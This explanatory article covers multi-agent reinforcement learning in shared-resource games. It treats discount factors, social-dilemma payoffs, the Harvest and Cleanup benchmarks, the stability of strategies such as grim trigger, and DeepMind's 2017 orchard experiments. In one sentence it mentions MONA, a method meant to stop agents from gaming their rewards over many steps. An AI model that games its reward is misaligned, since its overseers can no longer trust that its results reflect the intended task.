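# Short-horizon rewards in multi-agent learning and why they make stable cooperation hard to learn

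## What is a short-horizon reward, and when do learning agents count as cooperating?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that have scored well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learners in one environment, where each learner's actions affect the scores the others can get. Engineers use it for robot teams, traffic control and games. Researchers also use it to study the tragedy of the commons, an old problem in economics in which people who each follow their own interest exhaust a fishery or pasture that could have supported them all indefinitely.

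Learning agents fall into the same trap. One common explanation, which is partly right, is that their rewards are too short-sighted. Each agent is rewarded as soon as it takes a unit of the resource, but the damage appears later. However, "short-sighted" can mean several different things, and "cooperation" is almost as hard to define in a game with no explicit "cooperate" action.

### Agents, rewards and returns

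The basic terms here come from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of the agent picking each action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games of chess, and the environment resets after each one.

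Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and usually marks down the later ones. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward, r₀, counts, and textbooks call such an agent "myopic". If an agent can have one apple now or two apples a step later, the returns are 1 and 2γ, so taking one now is better when γ is below 0.5 and waiting is better when γ is above it. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a forked path with the same switching point, where the agent takes the left branch below 0.5 and the right branch above it, though the path stays the same.

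As a rule of thumb, a discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 1 step at γ = 0, 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. The formula is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step, forever. At γ = 0.99, that endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards. *POMRL* (2022), a study of planning with imperfect models, uses the term "effective horizon" this way.

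The rule is rough because a reward's weight falls gradually with delay. At γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.37 at 100 steps, 0.007 at 500 and 0.00004 at 1,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen share of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, including all but 1 percent takes 459 steps.

These numbers matter because 0.99 was the default in two of the field's founding studies, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Episodes in both lasted 1,000 steps. At the start of an episode, an agent with γ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to the apples it might eat at the end, though few people would call such an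 agent myopic.

### What "short-horizon" can mean

Rewards can differ in their timing. An agent that earns +1 whenever it eats an apple is rewarded immediately, while an agent playing chess is rewarded only when the game ends, based on the result.

How much the agent's later apples count is a separate matter, set by the discount factor or the length of the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that continue forever with discounting from finite-horizon tasks, which stop after a fixed number of steps, so that nothing afterward can affect the return.

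The designer also chooses who receives the reward. The +1 for each apple can go only to the agent that eats it or to every agent. Either choice leaves the timing and discounting of rewards unchanged.

A designer can set each of these independently. An agent alone in an orchard, with an immediate +1 per apple and a high γ, benefits from leaving some apples unpicked because it will eat the regrowth itself. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent comes close to learning the best policy of this kind. If eleven other agents are added to the orchard, most of the regrowth goes to them, so the first agent gains less from restraint even though reward timing and discounting are unchanged.

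The literature uses terms such as "myopic" and "short-term" loosely. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method meant to stop agents from gaming their rewards over many steps, uses "myopic optimisation" strictly, to mean γ = 0, or a horizon of one step. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, a paper on agents that dislike unequal results, open by contrasting "short-term individual incentives" with "long-term collective interest", which changes both the time scale and the beneficiary. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls its agents "purely selfish and myopic", in contrast with learners that weigh group payoffs or anticipate how their opponents will learn. "Myopic" there seems to mean that the agents don't anticipate how others will learn, not that they ignore later rewards.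 *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), on language-model agents that share an energy reserve, uses "operational horizon mismatch" to describe a pattern of behaviour, and explicitly not a discount factor.

The term "short-horizon reward" is most useful in a narrow sense, for a reward design in which mainly the immediate results of an act affect learning. The reward arrives at once, and heavy discounting or an early cut-off removes the later consequences. Rewarding only the agent that took the apple is a separate property, though the two usually occur together. They need different fixes. Raising the discount factor γ gives more weight to apples that regrow later but doesn't change who eats them, while crediting the whole group leaves those later apples just as heavily discounted.

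### From one decision to a whole policy

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and all the agents' actions. "Markov" means that, given the present state and actions, the earlier history doesn't affect this probability. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such games by their rewards. In cooperative games all agents share one reward, in competitive games the rewards sum to zero, and in mixed-motive games each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Agents that depend on a shared resource and keep what they take are in a mixed-motive game.

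Most of the early experiments used independent learners. Each learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment, even though they are learning too.

The simplest mixed-motive games have a single state and a single decision. Two players each cooperate or defect. R is the reward to each when both cooperate, and P is the punishment when both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when these inequalities hold:

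- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | fear |

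In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its own policy alone.

In a fishery, or a video game in which an agent walks, turns, eats and waits, behaviour consists of many actions rather than one decision. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back on a timer, and each agent can use a beam to knock the other out of play for a while. The researchers measured how often each policy used the beam. They called policies below one threshold cooperative and policies above a higher one defecting,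 and left those in between unlabelled because cooperativeness in such games is a matter of degree. They then had trained policies of both kinds play each other and used the average results to fill in R, P, S and T. If the four numbers satisfy the inequalities for some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

The dilemma therefore depends on two sets of policies as well as the rules of the game. Other thresholds, or policies from a different training run, could produce a different table. This is a weakness, but it is hard to see how to avoid it when nobody can write down the cooperative policy in advance.

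A two-by-two table also covers only two players. For larger groups, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. One line shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and a second shows what it earns by defecting. If the defection line is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, the motive for defecting is fear, and if it is higher at the right, where many do, the motive is greed. If it is higher everywhere, defecting always earns more, and the only equilibrium is for all to defect. Hughes and colleagues use these lines to define the many-player dilemma, keeping the earlier conditions except the one about taking turns.

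A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if, whatever policies the other agents follow, a defecting policy earns the most reward over the next k steps for every sufficiently small k. This definition ties dilemmas to short horizons, but Gathering probably does not meet it. Chasing and aiming at a rival takes time, and the reward for removing the rival comes only afterwards, so an agent should earn more over the next few steps by simply eating.

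### Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the evidence comes from two games, Harvest and Cleanup, which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lists as standard benchmarks. Both take place on a grid, where each agent sees only the part of the map around it and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. In the five-agent version by Hughes and colleagues, the probability that an empty site regrows an apple at each step depends on how many apples are within two squares of it: 0.05 with three or more (an average wait of 20 steps), 0.02 with two (50 steps), 0.005 with one (200 steps), and 0 with none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets the same +1 reward as for any other apple, but the patch then stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends.

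The numbers vary from study to study. Perolat and colleagues, who brought the game into multi-agent learning, used a more generous schedule, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast software suite of such games, use a harsher one:

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
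| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Apples next to a single surviving apple take ten times as long to regrow in the newest version as in the oldest, so raw scores from different papers can't be compared. The versions also differ in how agents can punish each other. Perolat and colleagues gave agents a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps and has no direct effect on anyone's reward. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fine that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Newer variants also hide the rules. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), apples have colours and stages of ripeness, and the stage that gives the most reward isn't necessarily the one that grows back fastest, so agents have to learn through play what restraint consists of.

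Cleanup reverses the problem. Apples grow in a field watered by a separate river. At each step, new waste has a 50 percent chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Fewer apples grow as waste builds up, and none grow at saturation. Hughes and colleagues start each episode at saturation, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the agent away from the field, where others can collect the apples its work makes possible. A variant in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also subtracts 1 from the cleaner's reward each time it uses the cleaning beam.

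Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents must refrain from taking, and Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which they must contribute. Schelling diagrams by Guo and colleagues support this distinction. They mixed cooperators, trained on a shared reward, with defectors, trained on individual rewards. On their Harvest maps, the motive to defect is fear. Cooperating is the better choice if all the others cooperate, but on the open map a single defector severely harms everyone else by eating the last apples. In Cleanup, the motive is greed. Apples don't grow until at least three agents clean, and once enough agents are cleaning, the next one gets more reward from collecting apples than from helping to clean.

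### Measuring cooperation

An agent's own return is a poor measure of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of the group. Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality in economics. It equals 1 if all agents earn the same, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve takes everything. Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive. Agents that eat steadily through a 1,000-step episode score about 500, and agents that strip the field evenly over the first 200 steps score about 100. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also count the waste that agents remove.

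No single measure is enough to show that agents are cooperating. High sustainability can come from agents that keep knocking one another out of the game, which *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes as exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map, and point out that agents that eat nothing score very well on this measure. The measures have to agree before the behavior can fairly be called cooperation, and even then it helps to watch the agents play.

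Cooperation also has to be stable, meaning that it persists while agents explore and adjust to one another, and survives an occasional defection. Agents explore by occasionally taking a random action to see what results. For simple games, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this stability precise. It proves that learning returns to a set of policies after small disturbances if, in every situation an agent can observe, the action its policy prescribes earns a strictly higher expected return than any alternative. Evolutionary stability, an older notion from biology, instead describes whether a population can resist a few newcomers with a different strategy.

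Some apparent cooperation fails the test. Geng and colleagues study a one-off game in which a player can give up an amount c to provide its partner with a benefit b, so refusing is always better for the player itself. Two learners that start with optimistic estimates can still settle into giving most of the time if their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is one half when b is four times c. This cooperation persists because the agents explore too rarely to correct their biased estimates, and it vanishes once they explore more.

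Learners that never stop exploring occasionally deviate even from good policies. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) therefore measures the share of time two learners spend cooperating, rather than whether they converge to cooperation.

Two well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma show how much errors can affect whether players count as cooperating. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round. Either strategy can be a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, and without errors both give perfect cooperation. Suppose instead that each player picks the wrong action in 5 percent of rounds. After one error, two grim-trigger players defect until both err in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average,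 so they both cooperate in only 2.5 percent of rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift players respond to an error with one round of mutual defection and then return to cooperating, so they both cooperate in about 82 percent of rounds.

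## Why does taking more now beat restraint for a self-interested agent?

An agent may eat an apple it could have left to multiply because it gives too little weight to later apples or because it expects other agents to eat most of them. A small example shows the difference between these reasons.

### One apple now or three later

An agent finds a ripe apple. If it eats the apple, it gets a reward of 1 and nothing grows back. If it leaves the apple alone, 3 apples appear d steps later, and the N agents that harvest there split them equally. Each agent's share is 3/N apples, discounted by γ for each of the d steps, so restraint pays only if

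3γᵈ/N > 1

The table gives the longest delay, in steps, at which waiting is still the better choice.

| Harvesters (N) | Share of the 3 apples | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 109 | any delay |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 40 | any delay |
| 3 | 1 | never pays | never pays | breaks even |
| 5 | 0.6 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

In the top row, a lone agent with γ = 0.99 should wait for regrowth up to 109 steps away, while a more impatient one with γ = 0.9 should wait at most 10 steps. The columns show that sharing also shortens the wait. At γ = 0.99, a second harvester cuts the limit from 109 steps to 40. With five harvesters, the agent's share is 0.6 of an apple, less than the one apple it could take now, so it should never wait, even if it doesn't discount the future.

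The group would still gain from waiting. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 20 steps, the three apples are worth about 2.45 to the five agents together. But each agent's share is worth 0.49, while whoever eats the first apple gets 1.

This example favors restraint because it assumes that nobody else takes the apple during the wait. Suppose another agent has a 2 percent chance of eating it at each step. Then even an agent that would get all three later apples should weight them by (0.99 × 0.98)ᵈ, and the longest worthwhile delay falls from 109 steps to 36. The risk of losing the apple has the same effect as lowering γ to about 0.97. A patient agent among rivals can therefore behave just like an impatient one, so seeing an agent eat the apple doesn't show whether it is impatient.

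In economics, *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two participants whose catches jointly change a fish population. Each cares about its own catches into the indefinite future, yet participants in models of this kind typically take more than would be best for them jointly.

### How repetition can make cooperation pay

In the apple example, no agent reacts to what the others do. Agents that meet repeatedly can react, and this can make greed expensive.

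Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4). Both players use grim trigger, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which gives a return of 3/(1−γ). A player that defects earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, which gives 4 + γ/(1−γ). In general, cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ)

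Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

For these payoffs, the threshold for γ is 1/3. At γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25, while at γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5.

A discount factor of 1/3 corresponds to an effective horizon of only 1.5 rounds, so the threat works even on very impatient agents, provided that the response comes in the next round. On a grid, agents may take many steps to notice a greedy neighbour and respond. If each round lasts k steps, the discount factor between rounds is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 per step, γᵏ stays above 1/3 for rounds of up to 109 steps.

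Threats don't deter a myopic agent, because the punishment always comes later. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that predict one another's next move and choose the best reply for that round alone end up close to an equilibrium of the single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Kang does not expect these agents to reach equilibria that depend on later payoffs.

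The players also must not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because defection can't be punished later. Defecting in the second-to-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Harvest episodes have a fixed length, but an agent that can't observe the step count can't tell which step is the last.

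### Why mutual defection remains an equilibrium

Grim trigger is one example of a much more general result, the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. The theorem starts from the payoff that each player can secure however the others behave, which is 1 per round in this Prisoner's Dilemma. It then takes any set of average payoffs that the players could actually produce and that gives each of them more than this minimum. If the players are patient enough and see one another's actions, some equilibrium of the repeated game has those payoffs. (The theorem also needs two technical conditions, one of which is a source of randomness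 that all players can see.)

Full cooperation qualifies, but so do some very unequal arrangements. With T raised to 5 and the other payoffs unchanged, Garrido-Merchán calculates that one player can average 4.3 points per round while the other averages 1.01. The exploited player accepts this because it would be punished for refusing and get only 1.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the other player will always defect, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what the other player does later. Repeating the game adds better equilibria but doesn't remove this one. As Garrido-Merchán points out, readers therefore learn almost nothing from a report that agents reached "an equilibrium" of this game unless it specifies which one.

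Similar reasoning applies when the players share a resource. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let the players in the fish war base their catches on past play. Cave gave conditions under which the resulting equilibria are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse.

### Which cooperative strategies can learning agents keep?

An equilibrium is of little use to learning agents if learning moves them away from it. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied players who remember only the last round and take turns learning the best response to each other. A deterministic strategy picks one of two actions after each of the four possible last rounds, so there are 16 strategies. Only three can be the best response to themselves over a range of discount factors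 γ: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. When the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector, grim trigger needs γ above 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above 1/2.

Geng and colleagues extend the analysis to other settings. Their agents mainly use Q-learning, a standard method. The agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers apply the stability test described earlier to the game in which a player gives up c so that its partner gains b.

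| Setting | Cooperative policy | Stable if | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 0.33 |
| Same partner every round | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b−c) | γ > 0.50 |
| Changing partners, visible reputations | Help partners who appear to be in good standing | γq > c/b | γ > 0.37 if q = 0.9 |
| Environment with a good state A and a poor state B | Cooperate only in state A | γ > c/b_A | γ > 0.33 if b_A = 3 |
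| Environment with a good state A and a poor state B | Cooperate in both states | γ > c/(b_A−b_B) | γ > 0.67 if b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 |

All five conditions compare the cost c that an agent saves by defecting now with what it loses afterwards. Under win-stay, lose-shift, one defection leads to mutual defection in the next round, and then cooperation resumes. The defector loses b−c in that one round, so cooperating is better if γ(b−c) > c. Under grim trigger, the defector loses b−c in every later round, a larger loss that even a less patient agent will avoid.

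In the reputation setting, q is the probability that an agent sees its partner's reputation. A defector gets a bad reputation, and its next partner sees this with probability q and withholds b, so cooperating is the better choice if γqb > c. Halving q therefore weakens the incentive to cooperate as much as halving γ does. This condition rests on a large assumption, because Geng and colleagues fix in advance that agents refuse to help partners they see as bad, and test only whether agents will help good ones. Under richer rules for judging conduct, which treat refusing to help a bad partner as justified, agents can sustain the refusals too. The condition is then γ > c/b, if reputations are almost always visible.

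The two-state setting is the closest to a shared resource. Helping is worth b_A in the good state and b_B in the poor one. The next round is in the good state if both agents cooperate and in the poor state if either defects. Each agent sees only the current state, not what its partner did. When both agents normally cooperate in both states, one that defects loses b_A−b_B in the next round, and that loss alone can deter it.

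Exploration changes these thresholds. Suppose each agent acts at random in 10 percent of rounds, and so picks the wrong one of its two actions in 5 percent. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift rises from 0.50 to about 0.65 under Geng and colleagues' formulas, and grim trigger is stable only for γ between about 0.39 and 0.97. The upper limit exists because a grim-trigger pair recovers from defection only when both players cooperate at once. A very patient agent will therefore keep cooperating, losing c each round, for the chance that its partner cooperates by accident, instead of defecting as grim trigger requires. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, win-stay, lose-shift is stable but grim trigger is not.

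Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, doesn't appear in the table. Against a partner who plays it, cooperating now costs c and earns b in the next round, whatever happened in the previous round. If γb > c, the agent should always cooperate, even just after its partner has defected, and if γb < c, it should always defect. Either way, it has no reason to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as tit-for-tat prescribes. Usui and Ueda describe the same flaw. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, and either would earn more by not retaliating.

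For sufficiently patient players, tit-for-tat can still be a best response to itself as long as nobody ever defects. Agents that explore sometimes defect, so they learn about situations in which retaliating is not in their interest.

Longer memory does not rule out cooperation. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) presents versions of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift that use the last two rounds, and proves that such equilibria persist when the learners can remember more than two rounds.

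None of these conditions makes defection unstable. If both agents always defect in the repeated game, an agent loses c whenever it cooperates and gains nothing in return, whatever the value of γ. A high discount factor allows agents to keep cooperating once they have started, but it gives agents that start out defecting no incentive to switch. However, Geng and colleagues find in simulations that chance fluctuations in the agents' experience can lead them out of defection.

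### Why larger groups are harder

In the apple example, adding harvesters removed the incentive to wait. Geng and colleagues find a similar effect when agents do respond to the state of their environment. In their public goods game, each of k agents chooses whether to contribute c to a pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all k agents share it equally, including those that defect by contributing nothing. The factor is r_A in the good state and a smaller r_B in the poor state. Each round, the probability of moving from the good state to the poor one equals the fraction of agents that defect. Returning to the good state requires everyone to contribute.

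Contributing in both states is stable if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the proviso holds (1.35) and the limit is 4.35. Four agents can sustain cooperation and five can't.

When c = 1 and everyone else contributes in the good state, an agent in a group of four gets back 3/4 of its contribution, so it loses 0.25 by contributing. Defecting would raise the risk of collapse by 1/4, and the agent would lose 1.5 in a collapse, or 1.35 after discounting. The expected loss from defecting is therefore about 0.34, which is more than 0.25, so the agent should contribute. In a group of five, the agent loses 0.40 by contributing and the expected loss from defecting is only 0.27, so it should keep its money. A larger group reduces both the share of its contribution that the agent gets back and its influence on whether the good state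 survives.

Whether a higher discount factor helps depends on how many agents share the resource. With four agents, the condition holds only if γ is above 2/3. With five, it fails even at γ = 1, because the limit is then only 4.5.

A harsher policy can sustain cooperation in much larger groups. If agents contribute only in the good state, a collapse is permanent, and the limit on group size becomes r_A + γ(r_A − 1)/(1−γ). With the same numbers, the limit is 21, so a group of 20 can cooperate. The limit keeps rising as γ approaches 1.

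This policy has the same weakness as grim trigger. If each agent defects by mistake in 5 percent of rounds, the good state lasts 20 rounds on average, and it returns only if all 20 agents contribute by mistake in the same round. The larger limit is therefore of little practical use to agents that keep exploring.

### What a cooperation rate measures

If cooperation depends on a threshold in γ, an experimenter who sets γ has partly decided the result. Garrido-Merchán makes this argument about published cooperation rates, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, where grim trigger's threshold is 1/2. Suppose one experiment uses γ = 0.4 and finds defection, while another uses γ = 0.6 and finds cooperation. The results may differ only because the experimenters chose values on opposite sides of 1/2, not because of the learning algorithms.

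The agents' memory matters in the same way. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that can't condition on the past can't punish, so two such agents can sustain only mutual defection. A single bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. A third choice is whether the agents see a shared random signal, which they can use to coordinate, for example on whose turn it is to take more. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a cooperation rate depends on the discount factor, the memory and the shared signal at least as much as on the algorithm, and that a controlled comparison of algorithms must hold these three fixed.

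Memory and discounting also interact. With T = 5, tit-for-tat needs γ of at least 2/3 to be a best response to itself, because it punishes a defection for only one round. At γ = 0.6, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is worth 7.5, while alternating between defecting and cooperating is worth about 7.8. At γ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and alternating about 13.9. An agent whose memory allows only mild punishments therefore needs a higher γ than one that can keep punishing a defection.

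The argument is strongest when the discount factor is below the threshold, where each agent has a reason to abandon any cooperative strategy and better training can't change that. Above the threshold, cooperation and defection are both equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on how they learn. The founding studies' default discount factor of 0.99 is far above the thresholds worked out here for two-player games. If a round is short, the discount factor alone can't explain defection at that setting.

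Agents that share a resource may not need memory to cooperate. In the two-state game of Geng and colleagues, agents with no memory can sustain cooperation because the state of the environment reflects past behaviour. Similarly, an agent that remembers nothing can tell from a half-eaten apple patch that somebody has been greedy.

### What the thresholds assume

These calculations show whether any agent would gain by departing from a strategy that all the agents already follow, but not how agents would find that strategy. Usui and Ueda could check all 16 strategies by hand for players that remember one round. With two rounds of memory there are 65,536 deterministic strategies, and in Harvest there are too many to list.

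The simple conditions in the table also hold only when exploration is rare. As grim trigger shows, a modest amount of exploration can change whether restraint is better than taking more. Agents in training explore a lot, especially early on, when they have the most to learn about the value of restraint.

Damage is also easier to repair in these games than in Harvest. In the two-state game, a single round of mutual cooperation repairs any damage. In Harvest, a patch stripped by one exploratory bite stays bare even if the agents cooperate afterwards. The repeated games also assume that each player sees exactly what the other did. An agent in Harvest that finds a bare patch may not know who stripped it, and so may be unable to punish the right agent.

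## What do agents learn when they are paid only for what they consume?

With a discount factor of 0.99, both cooperation and defection can be equilibria of a repeated game, so researchers need experiments to find out which one learning agents reach. In two DeepMind studies from 2017, Leibo et al. and Perolat et al. trained agents that mostly received a reward of 1 for each apple they ate and nothing for anything else.

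The agents in both studies were deep Q-networks. In this form of Q-learning, a neural network estimates the return from each action using the part of the map the agent can see, and the agent learns from samples of its stored recent experience. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Agents began by acting entirely at random and slowly reduced their random actions to 10 percent.

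### Fighting over apples and hunting together

In Gathering, apples regrow on a timer however many are left, so two greedy agents can't damage the supply and can only compete for it. Two hits with the beam remove a rival for a while, and the hits themselves don't change either agent's reward.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent hit by a beam stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them, an agent gained nothing by removing the other. The differences in beam use appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of beam use, the rate almost always rose.

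The researchers then had peaceful and aggressive policies play each other. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so it would do better to fight back.

Using the beam gets an agent more food only later, once its rival is gone. These agents must therefore have taken rewards that far ahead into account, so short-sightedness does not explain their aggression.

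The same paper describes a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the idea that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers better than one. Each wolf still learns only from its own reward, which arrives at the moment of capture, but that reward now depends on whether its partner is present.

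The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a wolf could be farther away and still count as present. Some learned to find each other first and then go after the prey, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. Waiting is a form of restraint, and the wolves learned it from immediate, individual rewards because the one that waited also shared in the bonus.

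Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. A more capable learner gets better at whichever difficult behaviour is worth learning. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but attacking takes skill because the rival moves. In Wolfpack, a wolf can catch prey alone fairly easily, but a joint hunt takes coordination. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma when summarised in a two-by-two table, so the table alone wouldn't predict the difference.

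### Twelve agents in one orchard

In Harvest, agents can also do lasting damage, because stripped patches stay bare. Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on a large open map and found that the group's behaviour went through three phases over thousands of episodes.

In the first 900 or so episodes, a phase the paper calls "naivety", the agents wandered and ate apples when they happened to find them. The orchard stayed healthy throughout each episode, and the group's total was already close to the highest it would reach. Agents tried the beam, found no benefit in it and soon stopped using it.

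Meanwhile, the agents learned to head for the densest patches of apples. From about episode 900, they did this so well that the apples had no time to grow back, a phase the researchers call "tragedy". At its height, the agents had eaten every apple by about step 500, roughly halfway through the episode, and no more could grow. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

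The group's earnings collapsed because all twelve agents had become better at harvesting. When a single agent's score falls like this, researchers usually suspect a problem with the training.

A recovery began around episode 1,500, in a phase the researchers call "maturity". Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival left more for themselves. Over time, they began hitting one another even when apples were more plentiful. The peace measure fell steadily, yet efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

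Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting apples at once. With time-outs of 25 steps, if each agent were hit once every 100 steps, an average of three of the twelve would be missing, leaving nine to harvest. Efficiency and sustainability both rose, but this is hard to call cooperation because the agents preserved the orchard by forcing one another out of it.

The researchers also trained agents that had no beam and so no way to exclude others. Sustainability was considerably lower. The agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, and more training didn't teach them to hold back.

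### Would a single owner hold back?

The study's main control was a lone agent on a small map, with the same learning method and the same reward of 1 per apple. It came close to learning the best harvesting policy. An immediate reward for eating therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning restraint. A discount factor of 0.99 doesn't prevent it either, at least on a map where the agent can soon return to the apples it spared.

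The experiment changed the map as well as the number of agents, so we can't conclude that shared ownership alone caused the tragedy. The designers had made the large map too big for one agent to eat everything, so a lone agent there would have had no collapse to avoid. They tested the single agent on a small map instead, where even an agent moving at random sometimes ate all the apples.

Still, a small map probably makes restraint easier to learn, because the agent travels less before it sees what has grown back. A lone agent also learns in a world with fixed rules, while each of the twelve agents had to learn among eleven others whose behaviour kept changing. The single-agent control shows that an agent can learn restraint under these rewards, but not whether the twelve failed because others would eat the regrowth or because learning alongside other learners is difficult.

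Another experiment bears more directly on ownership. It kept the large map and all twelve agents but let only one use the beam. That agent learned to guard a territory. It roamed over a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. The apples inside its territory generally stayed healthy, while the other eleven agents stripped the rest of the map.

This fits the idea that an agent will look after apples it expects to eat itself. But one agent couldn't have stripped the large map even if it had tried. It could feed from only part of that map, so it may well have needed some restraint, though we can't tell how much from the result.

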